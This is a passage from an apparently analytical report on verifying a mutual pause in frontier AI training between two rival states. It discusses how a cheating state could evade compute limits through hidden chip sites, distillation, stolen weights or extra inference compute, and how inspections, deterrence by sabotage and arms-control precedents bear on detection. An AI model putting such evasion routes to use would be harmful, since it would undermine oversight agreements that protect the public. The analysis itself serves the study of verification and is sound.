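| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 48 | After 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 29 | After 6 months |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 14 | After 5 months |

Better data may account for much of the gap between the high and low figures. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by stronger models, which can raise a small model's scores at little cost. Some of the measured progress may not be real, because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. Companies publish little about the compute they use after the main training run, so most estimates account for that stage poorly. The older estimates also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho acknowledges that this could have made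 his earlier figure for the growth rate up to nine times too high.

The official should choose an estimate according to what A fears. Scher's catch-up rate is the relevant estimate if B is trying to reproduce an existing capability. It is less relevant if B wants to build something nobody has built, because B would have no stronger model to learn from.

### Whether small projects benefit

An earlier study found that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they didn't test might explain another factor of ten at most.

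Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16, according to Ho's summary. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend and conclude that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

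If they are right, an agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also prevent some progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available compute, after which capability stagnates. The paper adds that developers with fixed compute might instead invent methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

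But B's hidden site is large by the standards of this research. The experiments used no more than about 1e18 FLOP, and the extrapolation goes up to about 1e23, which 10,000 chips could perform in seven hours. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that someone with a few dozen chips could reach the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence that B couldn't, because B could already use the scale-dependent methods developed by 2023.

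Some algorithmic advances help at any scale of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that they could let developers improve models without crossing the compute thresholds that trigger regulation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate how capabilities might advance when compute is frozen.

### Research and extra computation during use

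B could look for better methods with very little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that developers could still have made half of them if each had been limited to eight H100s. That may overstate what a tiny group could do, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so somebody has to test them at scale.

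The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes using that need for large tests to detect unfamiliar techniques. Inspectors would compare the code of every monitored run above 1e22 FLOP with a list of approved techniques. They would notice an unfamiliar technique if B tested it on its declared chips, but not if B tested it at the hidden site, which could perform 1e22 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

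The research itself would not show up in a ledger or on a power meter, so A would have to watch people. MIRI suggests interviews and auditors placed inside companies, and argues that the critical researchers probably number only in the hundreds. Its author's "gut estimate" is that frontier algorithms would advance at about a third of their current rate if the top 500 people stopped working on them. But as Barnett points out, if B refused to open its military data centres, it would probably refuse to open its classified research programmes too.

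A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute to train it. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a larger one by using roughly 3 to 10 times as much compute per answer. That might be too expensive for a service with millions of customers but acceptable to a government with a few important problems to solve.

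A limit on training doesn't cover this computation. On declared chips, replay would confirm that B was running a permitted model, and the compartmentalisation test would cap the size of each job. To detect that the answers had become more useful, the verifier would also have to test capability under the same conditions. Nothing would record the computation at the hidden site.

### Starting from an existing model

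B may not have to train a model from scratch. Ho's review includes an older estimate that a single improvement made after the main training run is usually equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. For early reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about ten times the training compute. Suppose B took a permitted model of 5e25 FLOP and achieved a tenfold gain with another 1e24 FLOP of training. The total would be 5.1e25 FLOP, well below the limit, but the model might perform like one trained with 5e26.

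The broader wording of B's claim counts inherited compute, so it would catch a model that crossed the limit in small steps. It wouldn't catch this model, because the limit applies to total operations and the extra training improves capability without pushing that total over the limit. The ledger would list the extra training if it took place on declared chips, but the hidden site could do it in about three days.

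Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, takes even less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation now happens on a large scale. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports a claim by Anthropic that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. It also cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, and compares the effect to having four times as many chips. If B's hidden site benefited as much, it could match the named run in about 72 days. This figure is rough because the estimate is for a whole country's industry.

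The company that owns the stronger model is best placed to notice distillation, because it sees the questions sent to the model. Inspectors in B would see only a small permitted training run, or nothing if the training happened at the hidden site. However, Ho notes that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't give access to a higher one, so it helps B follow A much more than overtake it.

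B might also obtain the weights of a model that has already been trained. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so 80,000 Hours' figures suggest that anyone can start perhaps half a year behind the frontier without training anything. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, according to Barnett (2026). If one copy needed eight chips, B's hidden site could run 1,250 copies at once.

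Checks on training in B would miss stolen weights as well as published ones. Replay on declared chips could confirm that only approved models were running there, but the hidden site could run anything. A's best protection against theft is security at its own companies, including the checks on outgoing traffic that researchers have proposed for detecting stolen weights. A model can also enter B from a data centre abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia servers there and planned to fly home with it. A network tap on a data centre in B would not have recorded that training.

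A model that B finished before monitoring began creates the same problem without any theft. An evaluator could test the existing models that B listed, but to learn about an unlisted one, A would need a whistleblower, an intelligence source or evidence of its use.

### How fast a covert project would progress

The AI Futures Project expects covert projects to be slow because they would have few chips. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The covert project would therefore have about 0.5% as much research computing as everyone else combined.

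How much slower a hidden programme would be with less compute depends on how research speed responds to compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its economic model that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Under that assumption, a project with 1/200 of the compute would advance about 14 times more slowly. It would be 200 times slower if speed were directly proportional to compute, and less than four times slower if speed followed the fourth root. Nobody has measured the relationship well enough to choose between these rules.

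"Slow" here is relative to the rest of the world. The same 500,000 chips could complete B's named run in about six days. They could also run the supporting experiments, which take up most of the work because a final training run uses only a minority of a company's research compute, according to Epoch AI. If the named run used a third of the project's compute, B's site of 10,000 chips would need about 870 days for the whole project.

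The main reply is that a small project can copy what larger ones discover. In Gan's model, a follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is about 0.11, so ideas from the leader close about 11% of the gap each month. With a follower six months behind, 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. If a hidden project had only 1/200 of that follower's research compute, its own research would almost stop, but its total progress would still begin at about 83% of the follower's speed. It would slow down as it approached the leader and would then depend on its own research to get any further.

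This calculation favours the hidden project because Gan's formula assumes that a follower can absorb ideas without using any chips. In practice, the follower would have to train models to use those ideas. The 81% comes from an illustrative calibration. Gan took the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the result isn't independent evidence against that organisation's view.

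The AI Futures plan requires companies to publish all their AI research, which makes copying easier for a covert project. To compensate, the plan slows progress in algorithms and lets computing grow, since ideas can leak but chips can't. A huge library of training tasks, or software tuned to particular chips, is harder to copy than a new network design, which may fit in a short paper.

Critics in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario worry about a much larger discovery, an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If both governments knew of it, each could run it in secret. Another participant thought this unlikely, saying that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. That figure is close to the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues. Their estimate describes past progress and rests on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude,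 so it can't rule out a new kind of algorithm.

A longer pause might also help a cheat. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, but only 5.74 months if it breaks out two years into the pause, because its compute has kept growing. This applies to a country that could suddenly turn its declared chips to forbidden research. A hidden site with a fixed number of chips wouldn't speed up like that, and MIRI expects hidden chips to wear out.

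Automated research could change the comparison more than any of this. Barnett (2026) argues that if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they could drive rapid progress without a large training run. B's 1,250 copies might then do the work of human recruits whose absence A could notice. The declared projects would have far more copies, so B wouldn't necessarily gain on them. But checks that rely on interviews and informants would lose much of their value.

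Whether such research would accelerate without limit depends on r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. According to Ho, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. He thinks they are too low because they assume only threefold yearly progress, but also too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He leans towards expecting a serious shortage of compute, but gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

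The official can therefore accept the AI Futures Project's conclusion if progress needs ever larger runs, new ideas reach B slowly, and people still do most of the research. If ideas spread freely but the other two conditions hold, a hidden project could probably follow the frontier but not pass it. If AI systems could make large gains on fixed hardware, even 10,000 chips might be enough to overtake a country that had stopped.

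MIRI discusses testing these assumptions with a supervised "shadow" project, which international authorities would run with only as many chips as they think a covert project could have. The results would be better evidence than any current model. MIRI is undecided about the idea because the shadow project might itself produce the dangerous system that the agreement is meant to prevent.

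## How remaining doubt affects the choice to race

The official in A now has an estimate of how likely B is to be cheating and some idea of what a hidden programme could do. Whether A should keep holding back also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. In a simple model, racing costs A an amount C whatever B does, because it is expensive and makes an accident more likely. Holding back costs A nothing if B is honest and an amount L if B is cheating. If p is the probability that B is cheating, A expects to lose C by racing and pL by holding back, so restraint is better when

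p < C/L.

Suppose that C is 10 in some arbitrary unit. The table applies two values of L to the doubts calculated earlier for B.

| Doubt about B | Expected loss from restraint if L = 200 | Expected loss from restraint if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1%, after the audit alone | 18 | 91 |
| 2.9%, after one clean search | 5.8 | 29 |
| 0.9%, after a second, independent search | 1.8 | 9 |

With L at 200, the limit is 5%. The audit alone doesn't support restraint, but the audit and one clean search do. With L at 1,000, the limit is 1%, and A needs the second search as well.

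A search can change A's decision only if it moves the doubt across the limit. The first search does this if L is between about 110 and 340, and the second if L is between about 340 and 1,100. If the searches share the blind spots described earlier, the doubt never falls below 2.0%, and no number of searches can justify restraint if L is above about 500.

The model leaves out a great deal. A could respond to doubt by preparing to race without starting, and B's conduct may depend on A's. The cost of racing probably also depends on B, since two countries racing at once are more dangerous than one. If racing costs C₀ against an honest B and C₁ against a cheating one, the rule becomes

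p/(1 − p) < C₀/(L − C₁).

With C₀ at 10, C₁ at 60 and L at 200, the limit rises from 5% to 6.7%. If C₁ were as large as L, A should hold back even if it were certain B was cheating, because racing would not reduce the loss.

A proof of restraint can matter only to a government that would rather hold back if it knew its rival was holding back too. If A expected to gain from racing against an honest B, C would be negative and even a perfect proof would not change A's choice. Some company leaders have expressed a preference for mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and that Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

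### Decisive and temporary leads

L depends mostly on how long B's advantage would last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two kinds of military advantage that advanced AI might give a country. With "subnuclear dominance" it could subdue its rivals in many situations, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly" it could dominate them completely. They think a country whose AI systems took over AI research might keep its lead for years or indefinitely.

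An official who expects this might put L at 1,000 or more. A colleague who expects B to gain six months before A catches up might put it at 200 or less. They could both accept the same proof and the same estimate of 2.9%, yet the first would race and the second would hold back. More evidence about B's data centres might not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what happens after somebody gets ahead. Evidence about how quickly followers catch up would be more useful.

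A single value of L also hides differences between large and small programmes. In the earlier example, 824 countries passed the audit and the search, and among them were 20 with small hidden sites and 4 with large ones. If a small site would cost A 50 and a large one 1,000, the expected loss from restraint is

(20 × 50 + 4 × 1,000) / 824 ≈ 6.1.

That is less than the loss from racing, even though a large programme would be disastrous. An official who assumed the worst loss for every possible site would calculate a loss of 29 and choose to race.

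Beliefs about accidents affect C in the same way. If A thought racing was five times as dangerous, C would be 50 and the limit for L = 1,000 would rise to 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials will instead accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. By the time of the test, Germany had been defeated, so the Manhattan Project was no longer racing Germany.

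### Inspection games

The rule p < C/L treats p as given, but B can decide whether to cheat after considering how A inspects. Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends an ordinary statistical test, in which an analyst decides whether the data are consistent with honest behaviour, to cases where the inspected party may have chosen its actions strategically.

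An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose B gains 10 from a violation that A misses and loses 90 from one that A catches. If A inspects with probability q and an inspection always works, B does better by complying when

90q > 10(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 10%.

Suppose also that A loses 1 by inspecting and 200 by missing a violation, and that catching the violation avoids the larger loss. If neither side can commit to a strategy, B cannot always comply in equilibrium, because A would then stop inspecting and B would start to cheat. Instead, A inspects 10% of the time and B cheats 0.5% of the time (1/200), the rate at which A is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A heavier penalty would let A inspect less often but wouldn't reduce B's cheating.

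A can do better by announcing its inspection rate and binding itself to it. If A commits to a rate just above 10%, B's best choice is always to comply. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) calls this "leadership". The advantage of committing gives A a reason to write the inspection rate into an agreement instead of deciding each year whether inspections are worth the money.

Better inspection lowers the risk in this example because it can reveal only violations. The result holds only if B weighs gains against losses and believes that A will carry out both the inspections and the penalty. If each inspection found only 70% of violations, A would have to inspect more than 14% of the time. A could not inspect a site whose location it did not know, so the result applies much better to declared facilities than to hidden ones.

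Inspectors may also have fewer visits than there are periods in which B could cheat. Von Stengel shows that in a game of this kind, an inspector who commits to a strategy can induce compliance as long as some inspections remain. If A had six visits a year and used the last in June, B would have six months with no risk of a visit. The agreement could avoid this by giving A a chance of an extra visit every month, however many visits it had already made.

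### When knowing the rival's strength raises the risk

An inspection can also show A how advanced B is. In models of technology races, such information can make both sides more reckless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity e measures how much it dislikes losing, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

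Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk when teams know nobody's capability, when each knows only its own, and when everybody knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Highest capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

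The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own increases the risk in the first row and reduces it in the third. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

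The highest score always wins in this model, so even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the probability that state i beats state j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, k is capability minus safety and m is "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.1 in k, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 50.

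Revealing both sides' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are nearly level reduce safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless m, which measures how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is high. In the case they plot, public information becomes riskier at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

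Decisiveness is how reliably a small lead wins the race, whereas L depends on what the winner gains and how long the advantage lasts. An official could believe the winner will dominate the world and still think luck will largely determine who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as researchers become more certain how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and American spending rose steeply.

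Their historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, which feared it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. When American officials discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

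People may also react to their position more than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices in a game where participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that know they are far behind to compete less, so the size of the gap may matter. How hostile the rivals are may matter too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state trailing a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

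B's evidence might convince A that B kept its promise but also reveal that the two countries are almost level. This could make A more inclined to race if both believe that a small lead would decide the race, but it is more likely to calm them if they think luck matters more. A should therefore decide beforehand how much it needs to learn about B's capability to check B's conduct. For example, A would learn less about that capability from a verdict on whether a training run took place than from a model's test scores.

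### When the news arrives late

The two models above have only one round, so nobody can react to a rival who speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading model is ahead of safety research. The firms can therefore avoid all risk if both advance at the same pace as safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

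In one version, a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of

delay × (1 − g)

before its rival can respond. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. Whether this temptation breaks the cooperation depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a common pace however short the delay is.
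- At intermediate levels, they can sustain it only if the delay is below some limit.
- If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it with any delay, because neither wants to run ahead of safety research.

The longest delay the firms can tolerate can rise steeply with the disaster rate. Suppose that a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's lowers them by 25%, both firms discount the future at 30% a year, and g is one half. With these invented values, the firms can tolerate a delay of about 1.2 years if the disaster rate is 0.15 a year, about 4.5 years if it is 0.20, and any delay if it is 0.25. Faster verification is therefore most valuable when both firms consider racing dangerous, but not so dangerous that they would tolerate any delay.

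Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment. This works only for models the evaluator can see, and it leaves some motives for racing unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into impatience, the harm to others that a firm ignores, and the contest with its rivals. Evidence that B has stopped presumably affects only the contest.

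### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that promises to stop will hold, because each side will fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They propose relying on a threat instead. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists by default and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

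In the inspection example, sabotage acts as a larger penalty. If B stood to lose 990 instead of 90, A could deter B with a 1% chance of detection instead of 10%. A severe threat can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring.

But A may not be able to observe B's progress well enough to know when to carry out the threat. If A acts too late, B already has the capability, and if it acts too early, it attacks a country that was keeping its promise. In the earlier example, B was still 59% likely to be innocent after an alarm, so sabotage would hit an honest country more often than a cheating one. B might also retaliate, or conclude that restraint gave it no protection.

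Late intelligence about a rival matters more when AI research moves faster. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would compress ten years of development into one. At that speed, if A's intelligence about its rival arrived two months late, it would miss as much progress as 20 months brought at the old pace.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that A doesn't need an exact measurement. B has to worry about what A believes, so the possibility that A will overreact may discourage B from approaching the line. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it implausible that companies could keep secrets from a superpower. They expect large data centres to remain vulnerable even underground, where construction could take three to five times as long and give rivals more time to interfere.

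They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody has to rely on espionage alone. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site was creating a forbidden model, which would limit the secrets exposed. On this view, MAIM and verification support each other, because the threat of sabotage would give B a strong reason to prove that its data centres were harmless.

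The reply is fairly convincing for a project that needs a visible campus and several years, but much weaker for B's hidden 10,000 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but a 15-megawatt hall inside a factory could look ordinary from above. A can't sabotage a site it hasn't found, and destroying the chips wouldn't destroy a copy of the finished model stored elsewhere. If B is unsure how A would react, it may also hide its work more carefully instead of stopping.

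### Past conduct, present strength and future intention

The official has doubts about what B has done, what it can do now and what it will do next. A proof of restraint affects some of these doubts more than others.

A sound proof and a good ledger can remove almost all doubt about what a rival has done on its declared machines, but a search that finds no hidden sites only reduces doubt about whether any exist.

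B's present strength is harder to infer. If B didn't do the named run, it lacks the model that run would have produced, but it might have an equally capable model from one of the cheaper routes described earlier.

Evidence about past conduct is least useful for judging intention. OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement-learning run was real, for example, but it ended on 28 August 2026. B could keep its promise for 90 days and start the named run on day 91. Its declared chips could finish the run in just under three days, so A would have very little warning unless monitoring continued.

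In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, however quickly they learn of each other's actions. At intermediate levels of trust, faster information can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. Faster information initially eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at an agreed date. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only after the average delay has fallen by roughly another three-quarters.

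The official can include future conduct in the original rule by letting p cover any violation that would catch A unprepared. Suppose there is a 2.9% chance that B already has a hidden programme and, if it doesn't, a 3% chance that it will break the agreement in the coming year before A can respond. The total is

1 − 0.971 × 0.97 ≈ 5.8%,

which is above the 5% limit for L = 200, although the proof and the search alone had brought the doubt below it. If continued monitoring let A respond in time to two-thirds of those later violations, the total would fall to 3.9%, and restraint would again be the better choice.

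## Setting a standard for acceptable doubt

The official's 5% limit came from invented costs. Real governments have no such figures, and they have usually settled how much doubt to accept by bargaining, with each other and at home. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections, and the United States asked for seven.

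ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomatic history, describes a disagreement over what counted as adequate monitoring. Moscow thought instruments outside a country's borders were enough. Washington and London wanted inspectors on the ground and feared that anything weaker would set a bad precedent.

Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, American negotiators had once insisted that any quota rest on scientific facts, not a political decision, but they later lowered their demand to 10 inspections and then to seven. Officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

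Suppose, for illustration, that Soviet territory produced 20 ambiguous tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three of the tremors at random would give a 15% chance of including the test, and inspecting seven would give a 35% chance. A seismologist could calculate those percentages but could not say which was good enough.

The dispute was also about more than the number of inspections. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told Soviet negotiators that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed that summer covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have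 required inspectors.

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises her account, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. For example, a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion's seismic signal, but how much this mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating this way would be and what would happen to a country that tried it.

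A harsher article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. According to the preface to a 1985 book by Allan Krass, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. The official in A could therefore ask a sceptical colleague what evidence from B would be enough. If the colleague says that none would, better monitoring won't settle the argument.

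### Effective verification

The US government's usual standard is "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined it during the hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. He said the United States should detect any militarily significant breach of the limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) records both versions.

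To apply this standard, A has to decide what counts as significant. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate, judged that none of the six INF violations in a 1993 presidential report mattered militarily. In one, Soviet crews had briefly parked missiles outside two sites where they were due to be destroyed. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. But it had passed 72 missiles of a banned type to three allies, and the United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own.

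The smallest violation that matters also depends on what the parties already have. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* gives an example involving a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. If China already had 200 to 300 bombs, enough secret material for 30 more might not upset the balance, but enough for even one or two would matter in a country that had none. Similarly, B's named run is less alarming if A already has a better model.

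If A decides that the named run is the smallest violation that matters, it still has to translate that run into something inspectors can look for. B would need 32,000 hidden chips to finish the run in 90 days, but only about 7,900 to finish it in a year. If methods improved sixfold, about 1,300 chips could reach the same capability in a year. A standard set as a number of chips should therefore also specify a time period and a date for revision.

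The amount of doubt A can accept determines the detection probability a search needs. In the earlier example, the odds of a hidden site were 0.1 after a clean audit. If a further search finds nothing, it reduces the doubt to 5% only if it can detect about 47% of hidden sites. Reducing the doubt to 1% requires a search that can detect about 90%. An official who asks only for "high confidence" has not specified which of these searches to fund.

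### Detection in time to respond

Nitze's definition suits missiles fairly well. A country that discovers its rival building extra missiles may have months or years to build its own, and inspectors can watch the illegal ones being cut up. It suits AI less well, because B could copy a forbidden model as soon as training ended, and an unfinished version might already be useful.

A therefore has to add up every delay between the start of a violation and its own response:

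time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < time until B benefits.

Suppose inspectors need 21 days to enter a suspect building, A's government needs 30 days to decide what to do, and the response takes another 60, for a total of 111 days after the alarm. B's hidden site of 10,000 chips would take 289 days to complete the named run, so the alarm has to come by day 178 of the run.

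If A searched every 180 days and B started just after a search, the next search would come two days too late. If A searched every 90 days, one search would come in time, with a 70% probability of success. If A searched every 60 days, two searches would come in time, and the probability that at least one succeeded would rise to 91% if the searches were independent, or to 79% with the shared blind spots assumed earlier.

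After a year of sixfold progress in methods, the hidden site would need 48 days to match the named run. No search could then find the site early enough, because A's procedures take 111 days. A would gain more by shortening those procedures than by buying better satellite images.

The declared machines are easier to watch, but they could finish the named run in under three days, or in about 29 days if a bandwidth cap slowed training tenfold. A would therefore have to prepare its response in advance, for example by keeping enough chips, data and staff ready to begin its own run within days. That might stop B from gaining a lasting advantage, though B would still have its model.

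Whether AI verification can be "effective" depends on what A means by denying B the benefit. If B benefits as soon as it has the model, A must interrupt the run, but if B benefits only by staying ahead for a year, A may still be able to respond after the run finishes.

### Who judges unclear evidence, and what happens next

In 1987 six American agencies tried to decide whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it probably hadn't, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it probably had. They disagreed mainly about how to adjust their estimates of each explosion's size for the difference in rock between the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation.

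Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 supported a larger correction, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, believes the administration had politicised the process to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban. He took part in the dispute, but the withdrawal suggests that the agencies should have settled the correction before arguing about the verdict.

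A mismatch in B's replayed computations could divide the agencies in the same way, with one seeing a chip error and another a false record. A and B should therefore agree beforehand on how many mismatches they will tolerate, what further test will follow, and which experts will interpret it. They should also require the experts to report dissent and a range of uncertainty. A panel can judge whether the evidence fits an honest explanation, but A's political leaders still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In some of the hypothetical failures in the AI Futures Project's plan, the monitoring works but the people responsible explain the alarm away.

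Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) sets three conditions for calling a treaty effectively verifiable: there must be timely remedies, detection must outpace attempts to defeat it, and the treaty must suit the other party's record and the consequences of a violation.

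A can scale its response to the evidence. It could answer an unexplained gap in B's ledger by asking for more samples, a refused inspection by suspending some trade, and a confirmed forbidden run by ending its own restraint. The agreement should set a deadline for each step. Otherwise B could keep A discussing the evidence for longer than a forbidden run takes.

The standard also needs a rule for small violations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the treaty's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, after inspections had stopped. Such a small excess would hardly change the military balance, but a pattern of them could show A that B was testing how much A would tolerate.

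### Why a state may refuse access

If A wants less doubt, it can ask B for more access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that access that reassures one side can also expose secrets that make the other less safe.

In their model, B can secretly invest in a weapon. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and A notices it with probability τ (tau). S is the value the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which A can use to reward B for complying. G is what B would gain from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished. If we ignore the lower value of future benefits, B will comply when

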